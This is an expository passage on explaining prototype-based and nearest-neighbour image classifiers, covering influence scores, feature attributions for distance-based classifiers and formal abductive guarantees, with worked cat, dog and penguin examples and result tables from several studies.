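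A prototype can be near an input and still have little influence on the network's head. For a training example with activations z, the gradient with respect to the weights of class j is (p_j − y_j)z, where p_j is the probability the network gives to class j, and y_j is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the network already gives a typical cat a probability of 0.999 for the class "cat", the factor p_j − y_j is 0.001 in size. If it gives an odd cat a probability of only 0.4, the factor is 0.6 in size. When their activations have the same length, the odd cat's gradient for the "cat" weights is 600 times as large. The typical examples that make good prototypes therefore tend to have little influence on a trained head, while unusual and mislabelled ones tend to have a lot.

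Hanawa and colleagues used three tests to compare 14 measures for choosing which training example to show. The first checked whether a measure ranks the examples differently for a trained network and for one with random weights. If it doesn't, its explanations can't be about the network. The second checked how often the chosen example had the class that the network predicted. The third checked how often, after the random merging of classes, the chosen example came from the same original class as the input. The table gives the averages for five of the measures.

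| Measure | Depends on the network | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | no | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | yes | 89% | 64% |
| Influence | yes | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine between gradients | yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Influence did badly because a few training examples had very large gradients. These examples scored highest for many inputs, whatever their class, much as a hub is the nearest neighbour of many inputs. The cosine between gradients avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on their length. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for choosing similar examples.

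The tests measure whether an example depends on the network and whether a user would find it a sensible comparison. None of them removes an example and retrains the network, so the results don't show that influence is bad at finding causes. A badly labelled lorry may have shifted the network's answer about a cat, even though nobody would accept it as an explanation by similarity. For the same reason, passing all three tests doesn't make the cosine between gradients a measure of cause.

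In a lookup, the nearest prototype has a causal role only in the last step. Saying that the encoder learned to recognise this cat from that picture is a separate claim, which needs evidence from retraining or at least an estimate of the picture's influence.

### Tracing closeness back to the input

One way to answer "near in what respect?" is to divide the closeness among the features of the input. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, do this by rewriting a nearest-neighbour classifier as a small network that gives exactly the same answers. For two classes and one neighbour, it works like this:

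1. For every pair of a stored cat a and a stored dog b, compute z = 2(a − b) · (x − m), where x is the input and m is the midpoint between a and b. This equals the squared distance from x to the dog minus the squared distance to the cat.
2. For each dog, keep the largest z. This selects the nearest cat.
3. Of those values, keep the smallest. This selects the nearest dog. If the result is positive, the answer is "cat".

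Steps 2 and 3 only select a pair of prototypes, so the final score is a single dot product, which splits into one term per feature. For the photograph at (3, 2), the selected pair is a = (2, 1) and b = (5, 4). Their midpoint is (3.5, 2.5), and 2(a − b) is (−6, −6). The first activation contributes −6 × (3 − 3.5) = 3 and the second contributes −6 × (2 − 2.5) = 3. The total is 6, which equals the difference between the squared distances, 8 and 2. Against the other dog prototype, (6, 1), the score would be 8, all of it from the first activation. Which features matter therefore depends on the rival prototype, so an explanation should name that prototype.

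With three neighbours, the answer depends on whether the second-closest cat is closer than the second-closest dog, so the calculation uses that pair. Bley and colleagues also average over neighbours around that position and shift the reference point m to make the results more stable. With these changes, the terms may no longer add up exactly to the score.

To test the method, they removed features from each input, starting with those the method rated most important, and recorded how soon the predicted class changed. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with lower scores for explanations that found the decisive features sooner. On nearest-neighbour classifiers, the method beat two common alternatives on nine of 11 datasets: occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and SHAP, which removes features in many combinations. On one set of small medical images, the method scored 0.189, while SHAP scored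 0.850 and occlusion 0.880. Removing one pixel almost never changes a majority vote, so occlusion gave little information about which pixels mattered. The new method needs about as much computation as classifying the input twice.

All of these datasets had two classes, and the classifiers compared tables of measurements or small images directly. A prototype lookup compares activations instead, so for the photograph the calculation would show that two unnamed units contributed 3 each. Finding how much each pixel contributed requires passing the relevance back through the whole encoder. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Gautam and colleagues used for their maps of KMEx, can do this, but Bley and colleagues did not test how accurate their method is when combined with it.

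Even an accurate map would show only where the relevant pixels are, not which of their properties mattered. In the JPEG experiment, a map that correctly marked the wing would have looked the same whether the network was responding to the feathers or to compression artifacts in them. To tell which, a user would still have to change one property at a time and check whether the network's output changed.

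### Facts that guarantee the class

Another reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees its class, so every other input that shares those facts gets the same class. Heat maps and lists of similar pictures don't give this guarantee.

One decision can have several complete explanations of different sizes, so no single one is *the* reason for it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that stores all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features. Three of them, (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), are labelled positive and the rest negative. The input (0, 0, 0) is negative. Its third feature is 0, which is enough to guarantee this because no positive example has a 0 there. Its first two features are also 0, and together they guarantee the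 same result, though neither is enough alone.

The same test works on activations. In the cat and dog lookup, any input whose first activation is below 3 is classified as a cat, whatever its second activation is, so the first activation is a complete explanation for a photograph at (2.5, 2). For the photograph at (3, 2), neither activation is enough alone, because an input at (3, 5) is equally far from a cat and a dog prototype, and one at (6, 2) is classified as a dog.

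Barceló and colleagues also study the reverse question of how little of an input has to change before its class changes. In one of their examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 4, and changing 13 of its 784 pixels changes the label to 9. The 13 pixels lie where the two digits differ in shape, so a person can see at once what the decision depended on, which makes them a more useful explanation than the nearest stored 4.

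Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the classification is NP-hard for all the distances they studied, so no known method is fast in every case. With straight-line distance, it is much easier to find a set from which no fact can be dropped, though another set may be smaller. In experiments, they computed explanations for hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored points. They report how long this took but not how large the explanations were.

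The digits were easy to explain because the classifier compared pixels. With an encoder in between, a guarantee about pixels would have to hold through every layer, which usually takes too much computation for realistic images. A guarantee about activations takes less computation, but the user would again have to interpret units that have no names.

### How large the guarantees become

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, state their facts in terms of prototypes, which a person can at least look at. Their example is a small ProtoPNet that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The prototypes have names only to make the example readable.

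| Prototype | Similarity to the photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying the similarities by the weights gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet's explanation for the answer "royal" would be its strongest match, the royal's beak. But another photograph could have the same similarity of 8 to that beak, along with similarities of 6 and 7 to the emperor's beak and neck patch. It would get 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The explanation fits both photographs, although the network puts them in different classes.

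To get a guarantee, Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of similarity until no rival can win. When only the royal's beak has been added, every other score could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for royal, the first three prototypes score 8 and the crest scores 0, so emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining scores to at most 3. The worst case is then 95 for royal and 81 for emperor, so royal is certain to win. The complete explanation consists of the beak and the neck patch, even though the neck patch is evidence for emperor.

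In real networks, the lists are much longer. ProtoPNet's explanations usually show about ten prototypes. A guarantee required an average of nine prototypes on handwritten digits, 25 on cars, 41 on CIFAR-10 and 239 on birds. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual explanations from these networks are misleading, because they leave out prototypes on which the decision depends. They concede that their own explanations are too large for people to read, but regard this as a finding about the networks.

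Wrong answers needed longer explanations than right ones. On cars, the average was 141 prototypes for wrong answers and 12 for right ones. An unusually long explanation could therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong. A more detailed version of the method lists pairs of an image region and a prototype. It needed 671 pairs on average for correctly classified birds but all 98,000 for misclassified ones, so the explanation of a misclassified bird amounts to a complete record of the input.

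The design of the network makes a large difference. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other networks with part prototypes and compared them on the same bird photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
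| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |

PIP-Net's lists are short because its head has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero, so only a few prototypes can affect any one class. A person could look through 18 pictures, although the number varied widely between photographs. TesNet was the most accurate network in the comparison and needed less than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, so shorter guarantees don't have to reduce accuracy.

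The explanations are long partly because the guarantee is strict. It must hold for every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. For example, there may be no bird that matches a royal's beak and an emperor's beak equally strongly. The length also depends on how the limits on the unknown similarities are calculated. For TesNet on photographs of flowers, one method gave explanations of 10,438 pairs on average, and another, which set tighter limits, gave 187.

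Unlike these networks, a nearest-prototype lookup assigns each input the class of its nearest prototype. The single fact that a cat prototype is nearest therefore guarantees the class, and the penguin problem can't arise. But "nearest" implies a comparison with every other prototype. If an explanation can use only measured distances, its length depends on where the input lies.

The photograph at (3, 2) is an easy case. It lies 1.41 from the cat prototype (2, 1), and the closest dog prototype to (2, 1) is 4 away. Any input 1.41 from (2, 1) is therefore at least 4 − 1.41 = 2.59 from every dog prototype, so its distance to (2, 1) is enough to guarantee that it is classified as a cat. The same reasoning works whenever an input's distance to its nearest prototype is less than half the distance from that prototype to the closest prototype of another class.

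The real photographs used by Angelov and colleagues are much less favourable. Their correctly classified Abyssinian cat was 26.1 from its nearest prototype and 27.7 from an Egyptian Mau prototype. The first distance alone would rule out the Mau only if the two prototypes were more than 52.2 apart, twice that distance. They can't be more than 53.8 apart, the sum of the two distances, so the photograph would have to lie almost on the straight line between them. If the directions from the photograph to the two prototypes were at right angles, the prototypes would be only 38.1 apart. The explanation would then also have to include the distance to the Mau, and probably the distances to many other prototypes nearly as close.
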